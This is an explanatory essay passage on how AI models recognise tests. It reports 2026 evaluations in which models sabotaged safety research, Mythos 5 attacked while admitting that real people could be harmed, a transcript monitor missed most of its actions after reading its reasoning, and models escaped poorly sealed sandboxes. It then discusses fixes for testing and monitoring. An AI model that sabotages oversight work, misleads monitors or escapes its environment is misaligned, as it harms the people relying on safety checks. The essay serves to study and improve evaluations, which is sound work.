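
It is hard to measure whether a model recognises a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use, and whether the models tended to do so. The ability and the tendency can differ greatly, as they did for Mythos 5. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, as the study of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested.

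In later tests of this kind, AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. AISI warns that these results should be interpreted cautiously, partly because models are becoming more aware of tests. The zero for Opus 4.7 could mean that it wouldn't sabotage real work, or that it behaves better when it notices a test.

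The formula also assumes that a model acts on what it believes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied AISI's incident by running simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

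Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right for models like Mythos 5, because it could have made the same excuse on the real internet. The recommendation is less clearly right for a model that has good evidence that a test is fake and would behave differently without that evidence. Replaying the test with the evidence altered can help testers distinguish these two kinds of model.

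A model's false belief can also mislead its monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose

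Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included a few exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out, and its rewards also discouraged unnecessary questions.

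Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. After the incidents, Anthropic trained another version from the same midpoint with a wider range of alignment exercises. Its reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

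Anthropic was selecting on an incomplete proxy. It could easily notice usability, but its tests showed little of what it was giving up. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such situations to its tests.

### Limits that remain true when the network is open

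Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the summer's incidents had different causes, but nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. Monitoring could have stopped the Claude runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

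Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. Anthropic has also added a monitor that can block an escape before it happens.

Its advice on prompts addresses how these four incidents began. Testers should list the permitted systems and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt that anything it finds is real.
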